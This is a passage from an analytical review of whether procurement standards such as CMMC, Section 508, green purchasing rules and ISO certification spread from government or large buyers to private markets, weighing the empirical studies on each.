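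Some suppliers do advertise the certificate more widely. San Francisco Circuits, a circuit board maker, tells buyers in its press release *CMMC Phase II Is Suspended* (2026) that an outside audit is worth more than a supplier's own assessment. This shows that one company hopes the certificate will attract customers, but not that it does.

Schoemaker claims more broadly that companies often extend the practices they develop for government contracts to their commercial business, and that the federal cybersecurity framework has become a "de facto standard" worldwide. The first claim is plausible, since running two security systems can cost more than running one. But Schoemaker doesn't compare contractors with similar firms that had no government contracts. The phrase "de facto standard" comes from the government's own summary of comments it had invited, and people who comment on a framework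 are likely to use it. The framework was also available to everyone from the start, so private firms could have adopted it simply because they found it useful.

CMMC may be poorly suited to private buyers even if the audits are reliable. Unlike a LEED certificate, which describes the building a tenant will occupy, a CMMC certificate describes how well a contractor guards government information. A hospital that buys circuit boards gets the same boards whether or not the contractor is certified. A carmaker that sends the same contractor its secret designs has more reason to care, but only if its files sit on the certified system. Many contractors limit the audit to the part of their network that handles government files because this is cheaper, so a commercial customer learns little about the rest.

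The older management-system certificates, such as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for the environment, cover an organisation's procedures more broadly, and large private buyers have demanded them for decades.

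## Did Section 508 make commercial technology more accessible?

Suppliers also vouch for their own products under Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, a US rule on technology for people with disabilities. Since June 2001, federal agencies have had to buy accessible information technology where it is available. A program must work from a keyboard, for example, so that people who can't control a mouse can use it. Images on a web page need written descriptions that screen readers can read aloud to blind users. The rule doesn't bind private customers or the companies that serve only them, so any effect on what they buy or sell would have spread from government purchasing.

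### What agencies and suppliers have to do

Congress first enacted Section 508 in 1986, but that version only told agencies to follow guidelines. Agencies applied them inconsistently, partly because nobody could enforce them, according to the U.S. Access Board's *Electronic and Information Technology Accessibility Standards Economic Assessment* (2000). In 1998 Congress rewrote the section, directing the Access Board to write binding standards and letting disabled people file complaints and lawsuits against agencies that bought inaccessible products.

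Agencies don't have to comply if doing so would be an "undue burden", and the rule exempts national security systems. When no product meets every requirement, an agency may buy the one that meets them best. In GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, eight agencies reported 979 of these "best meets" exceptions in force, compared with 45 for undue burden. The real number is probably higher, since about half of agencies don't track these exceptions. A supplier can therefore win a contract with a partly accessible product, so it has less reason to fix the rest.

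Suppliers use the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template to report how far a product meets each accessibility standard. Many post the completed template, called an accessibility conformance report, on their websites, where private buyers can also read it. Suppliers assess their own products, so these reports have the same weaknesses as defence contractors' self-assessments.

The legal scholar Yukins (2004), in *Making Federal Information Technology Accessible*, argued that Congress never settled whether Section 508 was meant to change the whole market or only the government's own technology. Disability advocates hoped federal purchasing would make all commercial technology accessible, but many in Congress wanted this only for federal technology. Yukins thought the consensus behind the law would probably have collapsed if Congress had debated the cost of changing the whole market.

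The disagreement affected how agencies chose products. Many advocates wanted accessibility to be a pass-or-fail condition, because an agency that scored it could trade it for other features. Yukins thought scoring would let agencies press for better technology without forcing important competitors out of the market.

### What the government expected in 2000

The Access Board's economic assessment considered the same three choices as the earlier model of a supplier's costs. The Board assumed that software companies would make their products accessible for all customers, while hardware companies would generally make a separate version for the government.

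Suppose it costs $2 million in programmers' time to make a word processor work without a mouse. The company has to spend this to keep its federal customers, however many copies it sells. Giving private customers the same version then costs almost nothing, whereas maintaining a second version would cost extra. The company therefore has no reason to make a separate version for private customers, even if they wouldn't pay more for the feature, and they can ignore it or switch it off.

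Hardware is more like the paper mill's recycled fibre, because extra equipment, such as a private audio handset, adds to the cost of every unit. The Board estimated that making copiers and similar machines accessible would add 5 to 20% to their cost. One copier marketed as fully accessible cost 73% more, but the Board left it out of the range because it seemed to exceed the standards.

The Board estimated the total cost at $177 million to $1,068 million a year. The table shows the main parts.

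| Product | Total cost per year | Part borne by federal agencies | What private customers would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office software | $110–456 million | $19–79 million | The accessible version |
| Software written for agencies | $10–52 million | All of it | Little of this software reaches them |
| Desktop and portable computers | $0–337 million | All of it | Often accessible already |
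| Copiers and other document machines | $56–222 million | All of it | Usually the ordinary version |
| Total, with minor products | $177–1,068 million | $85–691 million | |

In this forecast, all the spread to private customers came from office software. Federal agencies would pay about 17% of its extra cost, and private customers would pay the other 83%, or $91 million to $377 million a year. The total extra cost would be only 0.5 to 1.9% of a $24 billion market.

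These estimates rested on rough assumptions. The Board assumed that 30% of office software was already accessible and that another 40% needed only small changes. To estimate the cost of those changes, it looked at several software companies, where accessibility specialists made up 0.2 to 0.5% of the workforce. It assumed that each specialist also took up a year of a colleague's time, which brought the added cost to 0.4 to 1%. For the remaining 30% of software, it relied on industry experts, who suggested an added cost of 1 to 5%.

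One private company objected that customers without disabilities wouldn't pay more for features they didn't notice. The Board replied that this affected who paid, not how much the features cost. The company also objected that experienced programmers were scarce, so work on accessibility would delay other improvements. The Board called this criticism "completely valid" and admitted that it had not estimated the loss. Private customers could therefore get accessible software but wait longer for improvements they valued more.

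Another commenter pointed out that companies already sold many programs in several versions. The Board answered that it knew of no program sold in separate accessible and inaccessible versions. It also accepted that some hardware makers might find one product line cheaper than two, in which case private customers would benefit more than it had assumed.

### Early interest from private companies

Private companies showed interest in accessibility soon after the rule took effect. Moore (2001), in *A Federal Web Accessibility Mandate Generates Corporate Interest*, reported that WebABLE, a consultancy that assessed websites, was getting nearly twice as many requests from companies as from government agencies. Its clients included the computer maker Compaq and the investment firm Fidelity.

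This is one consultancy's account of its own business, and its founder, Mike Paciello, said one reason was that some companies expected the government to eventually regulate private websites. Congress was also discussing changes to the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which bans discrimination by private businesses. These companies may have been responding to a law they expected rather than to government purchasing.

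Moore also described at least three companies selling software that found or repaired violations of the standards. Federal demand helped create a market for these tools, which private website owners could also buy. Similarly, the architects who trained in green building because of city rules could then work for private developers.

The software industry liked the rule. Ruby (2003), who worked on regulatory affairs at Microsoft, called it "a carrot instead of a stick" in *Federal Regulation Creates Economic Incentives For Competition, Innovation Among Technology Companies*. Microsoft had chaired the industry group that devised the reporting template. Ruby argued that Section 508 encouraged companies to compete on accessibility without telling them how to design their products, and that public reports let each company see what its rivals offered. She also noted that, after two years, the paralysing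 lawsuits and bid protests critics had predicted had not happened.

Ruby's argument shows that a purchasing rule can avoid some of the conflict that a mandate causes, but not that it works better. A mandate reaches sellers that have no interest in federal contracts. The Access Board's assessment, for example, added nothing for the caption-display circuits in television sets because it assumed that a communications regulation already covered them, whoever bought the set. Competition based on published reports rewards the most accessible product only if the reports are accurate.

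Microsoft also had its own reasons to prefer a purchasing rule. It already had accessibility staff, and it sold so many copies that compliance would cost less per copy than it would for a smaller rival.

### Operating systems and office software

The case that accessibility features spread to private customers is strongest for mass-market software. Ruby wrote that Microsoft made only one version of each product, so features it added because of Section 508 would also reach home and business users. Agencies and private customers bought the same operating system, and each extra copy cost very little to produce, as the Board had assumed.

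An operating system can also make other companies' products more accessible. Microsoft's Active Accessibility interface let programs send screen readers information about what was on the screen. Ruby reports that the research firm Gartner advised Windows developers with scarce resources to use it to meet the Section 508 requirements. The government's rule thus gave developers a reason to adopt the interface, and a screen reader becomes more useful as more programs support it. This network effect also benefits private customers, such as a law firm with a blind employee.

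Section 508 may also have influenced companies abroad. Ruby quotes a 2003 speech in which Erkki Liikanen, the European commissioner for enterprise, said a European mobile phone maker had named Section 508 as its main reason for considering accessibility in its products and research. This is the most direct causal claim in this early evidence, but it comes third-hand from an unnamed company.

Much of the improvement predates the purchasing rule. In 2000 the Board reported that, according to its advisers and the industry, the major office packages, including Microsoft Office and Corel's, already met most of the provisions. The Board also concluded that the industry was adding accessible features faster than the Board had expected, based partly on a letter that the heads of more than 40 technology companies sent the president that September.

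Companies may have been preparing for Section 508, which Congress had strengthened two years earlier. They may also have acted because of disabled customers, the threat of lawsuits or the low cost of the work. A convincing test would compare programs that agencies buy with similar programs they don't buy, before and after 1998.

### How well agencies apply the rule

Agencies write accessibility into their contracts more often than they check that the products they receive are accessible. In the General Services Administration's fiscal 2025 survey, 48% of agencies said they almost always included all the relevant accessibility requirements when they invited bids. Only 30% almost always verified that the delivered product met them, and about a quarter rarely or never did. Agencies' scores for purchasing practice did not meaningfully correlate with the accessibility of the technology they tested.

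The average score for accessibility itself was 1.96 out of 5. Of the most-viewed public web pages, 37% fully conformed to the standards. The U.S. Access Board's *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* (2026) reported stronger purchasing practices but a continuing failure by the government to meet its legal duty.

Earlier assessments found similarly low conformance. In the first, under 30% of top-viewed content conformed, according to FedScoop's *Government not meeting minimum accessibility standards on federal websites, GSA report finds*. Government Executive (2025) reported that a third or less of agencies' most viewed technology conformed in the 2024 fiscal year. The rise to 37% isn't good evidence of progress, because fewer agencies took part in the latest survey and the questions changed, and GSA warns against comparing the years.

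Web pages and documents are also a poor measure of what suppliers sell, since agency staff write many of them. Software is a better measure. The 27 agencies that gave figures had about 47,000 programs and had tested 5% of them in the past year. Of the tested programs, 47% conformed fully, so the agencies had confirmed full conformance for only about 2% of their software that year. The untested programs may be better or worse, but the rule puts little pressure on suppliers whose products nobody tests.

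Agencies rely heavily on suppliers' conformance reports to fill this gap. They told GSA that the reports were still "inconsistent or unreliable", so they had to check the claims themselves. This is a complaint from buyers, not a measured error rate, and suppliers might reply that agencies interpret the standards differently. GSA is building a central collection of the reports so that agencies can share them. Adding agencies' test results would give suppliers more reason to be accurate, and making the collection public could help private buyers.

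Section 508 may have affected commercial products despite weak enforcement, because a software company can't be sure which agency will test its next release, and building in keyboard control from the start is cheaper than adding it to a finished program. But weak enforcement makes any effect smaller, as it did for Energy Star computers.

### Errors on private websites

Private websites remain hard for many disabled people to use. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility group, tested the home pages of the million most popular websites with an automated tool and found an average of 51 errors per page. It also found that 94.8% of pages broke at least one rule of the World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which governments around the world have adopted. The most common errors were text too faint to read easily, on 79% of pages, and images without descriptions, on 56%.

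The 2026 results were worse. The average rose to 56.1 errors, according to WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility*, and 84% of pages had faint text, according to Charity Times' *Charity websites among better performers for accessibility but challenges remain, analysis shows*. *This, Still Not for Everyone*, by the web designer Ott (2026), reports that 95.9% of pages had detectable failures in 2026, down from 97.8% in 2019, an improvement of less than two percentage points in seven years.

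Automated tests also miss many errors. HTTP Archive, which runs similar tests on 17 million sites, cites a comparison by a British government team in which every popular tool detected fewer than half of all accessibility errors. A tool can detect a missing image description but not a useless one. The share of pages that meet the guidelines must therefore be lower than WebAIM's figures imply.

US government home pages (.gov) had an average of 19.6 accessibility errors in 2025, compared with 49.8 for .com home pages and 23.6 for universities' .edu home pages. Ruby noted in 2003 that many educational institutions were copying the federal purchasing policy, but these institutions are also subject to disability law, so it is unclear whether the policy or the law mattered more.

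The gap between .gov and .com pages suggests that pressure on government websites has not carried over fully to private ones. But we can't tell from it how much did carry over, because we don't know how many errors .com pages would have had without Section 508. The pages also differ in other ways, such as advertising, which is rare on government sites. WebAIM found that pages carrying ads from most major networks had more errors than average. Its annual tests began in 2019, 18 years after the rule took effect, so they provide no data from before the rule.

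Section 508 predictably affected private websites less than operating systems. Microsoft sells Windows to federal agencies and risks losing those sales if the product is inaccessible. An online shop doesn't sell its website, so no federal contract depends on whether its images have descriptions.

Federal demand could still help the shop indirectly, by improving the software that people use to build websites. But accessibility also depends on the shop's staff, who can leave the box for describing an image blank or choose pale grey text on a white background. Home pages built with Shopify, a popular system for online shops, averaged 69.6 errors, compared with 41.9 for Drupal, a general system for managing web content. This doesn't show that Shopify is worse software, since shops tend to have crowded pages full of images whichever system they use.

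### Lawsuits, guidelines and companies' own choices

Some private websites have become more accessible, and disability lawsuits are one likely reason. Yukins describes a suit by the National Federation of the Blind against the internet company America Online. It ended in July 2000, almost a year before agencies had to follow Section 508, with the company agreeing to make greater efforts at accessibility. But the law was unsettled, and in 2002 a federal court in Florida ruled that the ADA did not require an airline to make its website accessible.

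Lawsuits have since become common. BeAccessible's *The 2026 Web Accessibility Statistics Report* (2026) counts 5,114 under the ADA in 2025, though this is a vendor's figure and should be treated with caution. Lawsuits are a more plausible cause of changes to private websites than Section 508 is, because a blind customer can sue a shop that sells nothing to the government. Given the number of errors, though, they too seem to have had a limited effect.

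WCAG is harder to separate from Section 508. The Board based its original web standards on the Consortium's guidelines, and the government revised them in 2017 to adopt a later version of WCAG directly. A private company that follows WCAG may be copying the federal government, obeying a court settlement or using the guidelines its web designers learned, and the resulting web page would be the same in each case. Section 508 may in turn have strengthened WCAG by giving the guidelines legal weight in a large market. A legal scholar whom Yukins cites suggested in 2001 that the federal standards might become the benchmark for judging private websites, even though they didn't apply to those sites.

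No study discussed here isolates Section 508's effect on private markets. The 2000 assessment was a forecast, Ruby and Moore relied mostly on companies' own accounts, and the later surveys measured accessibility but did not estimate what it would have been without the rule. Yukins reported that some observers considered Section 508 "an unqualified success" because its benefits had spilled over into commercial products. He found it less successful in practice and wrote that many agencies and suppliers had quietly resisted the extra cost.

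### From a purchasing standard to a law in Europe

European governments eventually went further than the United States. In the 2003 speech that Ruby quotes, Liikanen cited Section 508 as a reason to explore stronger accessibility requirements in European public purchasing. European standards bodies first published EN 301 549, a technical standard for public buyers of information technology, in 2014. It covers software, hardware and websites, and uses WCAG for web content.

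The European Accessibility Act then extended accessibility duties to private sellers of many consumer products and services, including computers, phones, online shops and banking. It took effect on 28 June 2025 (Agiledrop, *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*, 2026). The European Commission asked the standards bodies to revise EN 301 549, originally written for government buyers, to support the new law. By contrast, the US Justice Department's 2024 rule on digital accessibility covers state and local governments, not private companies.

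In Europe, the purchasing standard reached private markets through legislation. It gave lawmakers tested technical requirements that government suppliers already knew how to meet. This differs from spread through purchasing, because a shop that improves its website to obey the Act is responding to a legal duty rather than to anybody else's purchases.

There is little sign that EN 301 549 had transformed private websites before the Act took effect. In WebAIM's 2025 test, run before then, German home pages averaged 47.8 errors and French ones 53.3, close to the .com average of 49.8. Italian and Polish pages averaged more than 60. These averages mix public and private sites, and differences in language and web design could hide an effect.

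Agiledrop, a web agency, observes that accessibility got worse in the year the European Accessibility Act came into force. But WebAIM ran its 2026 test in February, less than eight months after the Act took effect, and most of the million websites it tested are not European. A fairer test would compare European online shops, which the Act covers, with similar shops elsewhere over several years.

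## Do government contracts change the whole supplier or only what it sells to the state?

Simcoe and Toffel counted private green buildings, and WebAIM counted errors on mostly private websites. Other researchers follow companies that win government contracts to see whether the whole company changes. A paper mill that wins a council's order for recycled paper might install cleaner machinery and use it for all its paper. Or it might run one recycled batch a month and make the rest of its paper as before, much as the ground beef plants sold schools cleaner beef than they sold to other customers.

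### Cleaner winners, or winners that became cleaner

Suppose mill A emits 40 kilograms of carbon dioxide per box and mill B emits 60. The council gives points for low emissions, so A wins the contract. A researcher who compares the two mills a year later finds that the contractor emits a third less than its rival, although neither has changed anything. Greener firms may also bid more often, just as the safer beef plants were more likely to bid for school contracts.

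Difference-in-differences removes this fixed difference. But A's owners may have decided to clean up the mill in the same year they decided to bid. The decision would then explain both the contract and any later fall in emissions, and the comparison would wrongly attribute the whole fall to the contract.

### Emissions across the whole company

The US Environmental Protection Agency lists 61 products that manufacturers can make with recovered material, including paper, park benches and building materials. Federal agencies must buy these products with the highest recovered content practicable, unless price, delivery, performance or competition would suffer. The agency usually recommends a range of recycled content rather than just a minimum, because it worries that manufacturers would treat a minimum as a target. A range reduces the risk that the best suppliers will do less because of a sharp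 cutoff.

Chiappinelli, Dalò and Giuffrida (2024), in *The Greener, the Better?*, studied 1,023 publicly traded companies with emissions data from 2007 to 2019. Of these, 356 won at least one contract for a product on the list, with first wins in different years. For each winner, the economists compared the change since the year before its first such contract with the change over the same years among companies that never won one.

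Winning a green contract lowered a company's emissions per dollar of assets by about 5%, with a margin of error from less than 1% to 10%. The reduction became statistically significant in the second year and then grew. Most of it came from direct emissions from the companies' own plants and vehicles, while the fall in emissions from the electricity and heat they bought was smaller and not statistically significant.

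Chiappinelli and colleagues found no sign that greener firms had won more of the contracts. Before their first green contract, winners' emissions per dollar of assets had moved in step with those of other companies. The fall in emissions afterwards also appeared when they compared winners only with companies that sold other goods to the federal government, or with companies that would win a green contract later. Across these and similar checks, the estimated fall ranged from about 3% to 8%. Ordinary federal contracts had no detectable effect, so government revenue alone doesn't seem to explain the fall. But none of these checks can rule out that companies adopted a green strategy and started bidding for green contracts at the same time, which would also make their emissions fall gradually after the first contract.

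The effect is surprisingly large given how little money was involved. The average winner earned $12.9 million a year from green contracts, about 0.04% of its $30.9 billion in annual revenue. It is hard to see why a company would clean up its whole business for that. The pattern within the sample is more plausible, since emissions per dollar of assets fell by 13% among companies with above-median green revenue and by less than 5% among the rest.

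The study also defines green contracts broadly, counting any contract to buy a product on the list, whatever its recycled content. By this definition, 10.8% of federal contracts were green, whereas *It's not easy being green* found a green clause in only 1.1%. The two studies cover different sets of contracts, but the broader count may include many purchases on which the requirement had little effect.

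Recycled inputs might not explain the fall in direct emissions either. Melting recycled aluminium takes about 95% less energy than making new metal, but a company that switches to buying recycled aluminium saves that energy at its supplier's smelter, not in its own plants. The fall in direct emissions at companies that don't make their own materials therefore needs another explanation. The study left out suppliers' emissions, so it may also have missed part of the programme's benefit.

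Total emissions fell by an estimated 21%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of almost half to a rise of 20%. If emissions fell by 21% and emissions per dollar of assets fell by only 5%, assets must have shrunk by about 17%. Yet Chiappinelli and colleagues report that winners' assets grew relative to those of other companies. That comparison may include companies without emissions data, which could explain the conflict.

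Huang (2025), in *The Role of Government Contracting in Corporate Environmental Policies*, found changes in suppliers' US plants after a reform of European purchasing rules. In February 2014 the European Union adopted two directives that encouraged public buyers to consider environmental and social aims. Huang compared American companies that already supplied European governments with American companies that didn't. After the reform, the suppliers' US plants reported more new measures to prevent pollution at its source, such as preventing leaks or modifying a process. In a broader analysis, a typical increase (one standard deviation) in public buyers' preference for green suppliers was associated with 7% more of these measures.

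This design handles selection differently, by studying companies that had chosen their European customers before the reform and so couldn't have entered the market in response to it. The companies also showed no sign of changing before 2014. However, the European Union passed a directive on corporate environmental disclosure that year, which could account for some of the effect, since companies that sell to European governments probably do more of their other business in Europe. Huang found that pressure from corporate customers didn't explain the results, which addresses part of this concern.

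Even so, Huang counted measures, not the pollution they prevented. European purchasing criteria can also cover how a supplier makes a product, so some of these plants may have been the ones that made goods for Europe. In that case, the change would be in the government's supply chain, not in the whole company.

### New to the firm or new to the market

A supplier can respond to a green contract by inventing a product or by starting to sell one that its rivals already offer. An invention gives private customers a new option, while another seller of an existing product may lower the price but doesn't widen their choice much.

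Krieger and Zipperer (2022), in *Does green public procurement trigger environmental innovations?*, combined two waves of Germany's national innovation survey, covering 6,373 firms, with a European database of public contracts. They counted a contract as green if the buyer gave weight to criteria such as energy use, emissions or noise when choosing the winner. Firms that had won a green contract in the previous three years were 20 percentage points more likely than expected to have introduced a greener product in that period. Across all firms, 35% had introduced one.

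The estimate for greener production processes was only 10 points and not statistically significant. A cleaner process usually affects everything a factory makes, while a supplier can make a greener product as a separate version for the government. The survey didn't ask who bought the new products, so some may have been sold only to public customers.

The results depend on very few winners. Only 94 firms won a green contract from 2006 to 2015, and fewer than 40 survey responses, about 0.5% of the total, came from firms that had won one in the previous three years. The 20-point estimate has a margin of error of about 18 points.

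To test for selection, Krieger and Zipperer checked whether firms that would win green contracts after 2008 were already more innovative by 2008. They weren't, after adjustments for size, industry and research activity. Winning contracts without green criteria didn't make firms more likely to introduce greener products, and may have made them slightly less likely to. However, the survey covers the same three years as the contracts, so a firm might have introduced a low-energy pump in 2006 and won a contract in 2008 because of it. Small and medium-sized firms that won green contracts in 2009–2011 were 37 percentage points more likely to introduce a greener product in 2012–2014, which suggests that contracts can also come first.

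Krieger and Zipperer conclude that the effect comes from firms with fewer than 250 employees, which depend more on any single contract. The estimated effect was 25 points for these firms and 11 points for larger ones, and only the first was statistically significant. But the margin of error for larger firms was about 33 points either way, which is too wide to conclude that they respond less. Half of the larger firms had introduced a greener product anyway, which left less room for contracts to make a difference.

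The survey also can't separate inventions from imitations, because a firm that copies a rival's pump gives the same answer as one that designs its own. Krieger and Zipperer expect that most of the products were new only to the firm. They cite Czarnitzki and colleagues (2020), who studied German contracts that explicitly required innovation. Those contracts increased sales of products new to the firm but already on the market, and had no detectable effect on sales of products new to the market.

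Government purchasing sometimes leads to a product that nobody sold before. In 2010 Norway's transport ministry held a competition for a car ferry. It required at least a 15 to 20% improvement in energy efficiency over the existing diesel ferry, and judged bids on energy use, emissions and innovation as well as price. The result was the world's first large, fully electric ferry. By 2018 its builder, Fjellstrand, had received 53 more orders for the same type, according to Krieger and Zipperer, who don't say how many came from private buyers. The competition was also more demanding than most green tenders, because it required an improvement instead of only rewarding one.

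The Dutch CO2 Performance Ladder certifies companies that measure their carbon emissions, set targets for cutting them and report their progress. Higher levels of certification can give companies an advantage in public tenders, and bidders can often promise a level and obtain the certificate within a year or two of winning. The company-wide version of the certificate covers the whole organisation, not just its work for the government.

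*The Innovation Impact of CO2PL-Based Public Procurement* (Ryu, Schotanus and Titl, 2026) examines whether companies' patents changed after they first won a tender that used the ladder. The researchers are at Utrecht University, but the study appears on the ladder's own website. The foundation that runs the ladder also supplied the certification data and has an interest in a favourable result.

Ryu and colleagues argue that a company can choose whether to get certified but not exactly when it first wins a contract, since that depends on rival bids. They therefore treat the year of the first win as close to random among certified companies facing similar competition. To see whether any effect is specific to the ladder, they also compare it with ISO 14001, a general environmental certificate that isn't tied to public contracts.

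The main difficulty is that few of these suppliers patent anything. Only 599 of the 20,223 companies that won Dutch public contracts appeared in the patent data, and many of the rest were construction and service companies. Ryu and colleagues considered four scores of patent quality and value, and only the technical quality score had a robust and statistically significant link to winning tenders that used the ladder.

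Ryu and colleagues focused on that score partly because of this result. If the ladder had no effect and the four scores were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test would be about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). They also argue, independently of the data, that the other scores include financial or legal elements that may not respond to greener technology. But one positive result out of four is weak evidence that the ladder leads companies to invent things. They acknowledge that companies may cut emissions through simple steps such as better logistics, which wouldn't appear in patents.

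In the United States, Chiappinelli and colleagues found that green contractors spent a larger share of their revenue on research and development after their first green contract, and they propose this as the reason emissions fell. Across all the companies in their data, higher research spending was correlated with lower emissions per dollar of assets and higher revenue per employee, but this is only a correlation. Spending specifically on environmental protection didn't detectably change, although few companies reported it.

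Emissions fell by about 11% at companies that had spent relatively little on research and hardly at all at the others. This looks more like companies catching up with their industry than inventing cleaner technology.

### After the contract ends

A contractor may drop a practice once nobody is paying for it. Chiappinelli and colleagues describe the fall in emissions as lasting well beyond the contract, but they counted time from a company's first green contract. Winners averaged about 22 green contracts a year, so many probably still had government customers when their emissions were lowest.

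*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) provides a better test by following American workplaces after their obligations ended. For decades, the US government required its larger contractors to take active steps to recruit minority workers. The duty covered a contractor's whole workforce, not only the people working on the government's order. Miller compared workplaces where the rule began to apply, and later stopped applying, in different years.

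In the five years after a workplace first came under the rule, the black share of its employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing at a similar pace after the rule stopped applying. Miller argues that the growth continued partly because the rule had led employers to improve how they screened applicants.

This explanation fits the earlier model of a supplier's costs. Better screening costs money to set up, but once an employer has paid for it, it can keep using it for every hire, much as an AI company might keep a safety test it had built for a government customer. Recycled fibre adds to the cost of every box, so a mill whose private customers won't pay for it has a reason to stop using it when the contract ends. The effects of a requirement should therefore last longer when most of its cost comes at the start.

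Some former contractors may also have kept their new practices because they hoped to win government work again. In that case, the rule's effect on them might fade if the government abolished it for everyone.

### A changed supplier is not yet a changed market

If a mill with a fifth of the market wins a government contract and cuts its emissions per box of paper by 5% while its rivals change nothing, the market's average emissions per box fall by only about 1%. The mill's private customers may not notice the change, because paper made with less energy can be identical to the old paper.

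A green contractor could also supply the government by diverting green products from private buyers, a form of crowding out. Chiappinelli and colleagues found no evidence of this. After winners' first green contract, their revenue from customers other than the federal government rose, while their federal sales of ordinary products fell. But these companies were growing faster than others before they won, so the economists don't claim that the contracts caused the rise.

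Their measure of private sales is also crude. It is a company's total revenue minus its federal contracts, so it includes sales to state and foreign governments and sales of products with no recycled content. It would show growth in private sales for a mill that sold all its recycled paper to federal agencies and more ordinary paper to law firms.

Higher productivity could eventually help private customers by lowering prices. Chiappinelli and colleagues estimate that contract winners' revenue per employee rose by about 10%, though this took four or five years to appear. The estimate comes from a much larger sample that includes companies without emissions data, so it doesn't show that the companies that became cleaner also became more productive. Revenue per employee can also rise because a company charges more.

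A market can become cleaner without any supplier changing if clean companies take sales from dirty ones. Chiappinelli and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, the lack of clear reductions in winners' total emissions might not be a problem. They also warn that if a few large green contractors keep growing, there could be less competition for later contracts. None of the four studies of green contracts measured which rivals lost sales, so it is unclear whether winners took sales from dirtier companies or equally clean ones.

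Comparing contract winners with other companies can hide a change in the whole market, just as a city rule looks weaker than it was when its effects spread to the control cities. If rivals quickly copied the winning mill's cheaper way to clean old fibre, every mill would improve and the contract would seem to have had no effect. These studies can therefore show that a contract changed a supplier, but to detect spread, researchers also have to measure what private customers buy.

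## What do the standards of large private buyers show?

Large companies also attach conditions to what they buy. Suppliers may comply with a city's purchasing rules because they expect the city to regulate them next. Companies can't pass laws, so their standards are a cleaner test of buying power, although researchers still have to separate the effects of a standard from whatever else was happening when the company adopted it.

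### Codes, audits and lost orders

A supplier code of conduct sets out what a company expects of the firms it buys from. *Responsible Sourcing?* (Alfaro-Ureña, Faber and colleagues, 2022) describes Panasonic's 2016 code as typical. It required suppliers worldwide to give workers at least one day off in seven, limit the working week to no more than 60 hours, promptly pay at least the legal minimum wage, let workers join a union, and provide safety training.

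Companies often write the code into their contracts and use third-party audits to check compliance, according to VoxEU's *Responsible sourcing*. Under Walmart's audit policy, the supplier picks an audit programme from an approved list, arranges and pays for the audit, sends Walmart the results by a deadline and fixes any problems. This keeps Walmart's costs low, but it gives auditors a reason to please the suppliers who pay them. The approved list is a partial safeguard, since a programme that Walmart removed would lose a lot of business.

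Suppliers that violate the code risk losing orders. As with the Energy Star rule for federal computers, that risk deters violations only if the buyer is likely to notice them and act.

Companies differ in how much they want to find violations of their sourcing codes. Alfaro Ureña, Faber and colleagues (2024), in *The promise and pitfalls of responsible sourcing in global value chains*, suggest that some leaders adopt codes out of altruism, while others want to attract customers or avoid bad publicity from a workplace accident. A company that mainly wants a better image has less reason to look hard for violations.

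### Quality and environmental certificates

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for how organisations manage their work. To earn an ISO 9001 certificate, a firm must convince an outside auditor that it has procedures for controlling quality and follows them. ISO 14001 requires the same for environmental management. ISO 9001, part of the ISO 9000 family, dates from 1987 and drew partly on rules that the American and British armed forces had applied to their suppliers.

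By the end of 2003, more than 560,000 sites in 152 countries held ISO 9000 certificates. The usual explanation is that European firms certified first and required their suppliers, including foreign ones, to do the same, and that the standard then spread to firms in the suppliers' countries that didn't export to Europe. Corbett (2006), in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, identified four conditions that must all hold if this explanation is true and tested them on a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries. The results were consistent with the standard having spread partly from customers to suppliers.

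A certification requirement can spread to firms that the original buyer has never dealt with. If a carmaker requires certificates from 100 suppliers, and each of them requires certificates from five of its own suppliers, up to 500 more firms will get certified. A government can also reach indirect suppliers with a flow-down clause, but only for work on its own contracts. A certified parts maker may ask its suppliers for certificates whoever the final customer is.

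The earlier model of a supplier's costs helps explain why ISO 9001 spread so widely. Keeping separate procedures for customers who want a certificate and for everyone else costs more than keeping one set, and the procedures add little to the cost of each additional unit. A firm can also show its ISO 9001 certificate to every customer, whereas the US defence department's cybersecurity certificate covers only the systems that hold government information.

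Supply chains explain less about the spread of ISO 14000, the environmental standard, than about the spread of ISO 9000, the quality standard. Albuquerque, Bronnenberg and Corbett (2007), in *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 Certification*, used data on 56 countries over nine years to compare ways certification might spread between countries. ISO 9000 spread mainly between neighbours and trading partners, while ISO 14000 spread between neighbours and culturally similar countries. Delmas and Montes Sancho (2011) note that other research had found trade, along with national institutions, important for the early adoption of ISO 14001 too. A weaker role for trade would make sense, because a supplier's faulty brakes harm a carmaker more directly than the supplier's pollution does.

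### Better firms or just certified ones?

An ISO 9001 auditor checks whether a firm follows its procedures, not whether its products are good, so a mill that makes poor paper could earn the certificate if its process is consistent and well documented.

Several studies nevertheless find that certified firms do better. Corbett and two colleagues found that publicly traded American manufacturers outperformed similar firms financially in the years after they were certified. Michael Toffel and David Levine compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that those with ISO 9001 were more likely to survive than matched companies without it. The certified companies that survived also had faster growth in sales, employment and wages. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that American facilities with ISO 14001 cut their toxic emissions faster than those without it.

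Selection could account for some of this. Managers who expect to grow have more reason to pay for a certificate, and matching can't control for their plans. Winning a customer who requires the certificate would also raise sales, even if the firm's work didn't change. That is a real gain for the firm, but it may come at the expense of uncertified rivals.

The evidence on trade fits both views. *International Standards and International Trade* found that ISO 9000 increased trade between pairs of countries because certificates signalled quality and gave firms a common language. Countries with many certificates, mostly European, benefited most. For countries with few, the cost of complying made the standard a barrier to trade.

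A requirement can also make a certificate less informative. Suppose 20 of a carmaker's 100 suppliers are well run. If all 20 choose to certify, along with five others, a certified supplier has an 80% chance of being well run. If the carmaker then insists that all 100 certify, the figure falls to 20%, unless certifying improves some of the other suppliers. We therefore can't use evidence from firms that certified voluntarily to determine how much a mandate would achieve.

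### Multinationals' codes in Costa Rica

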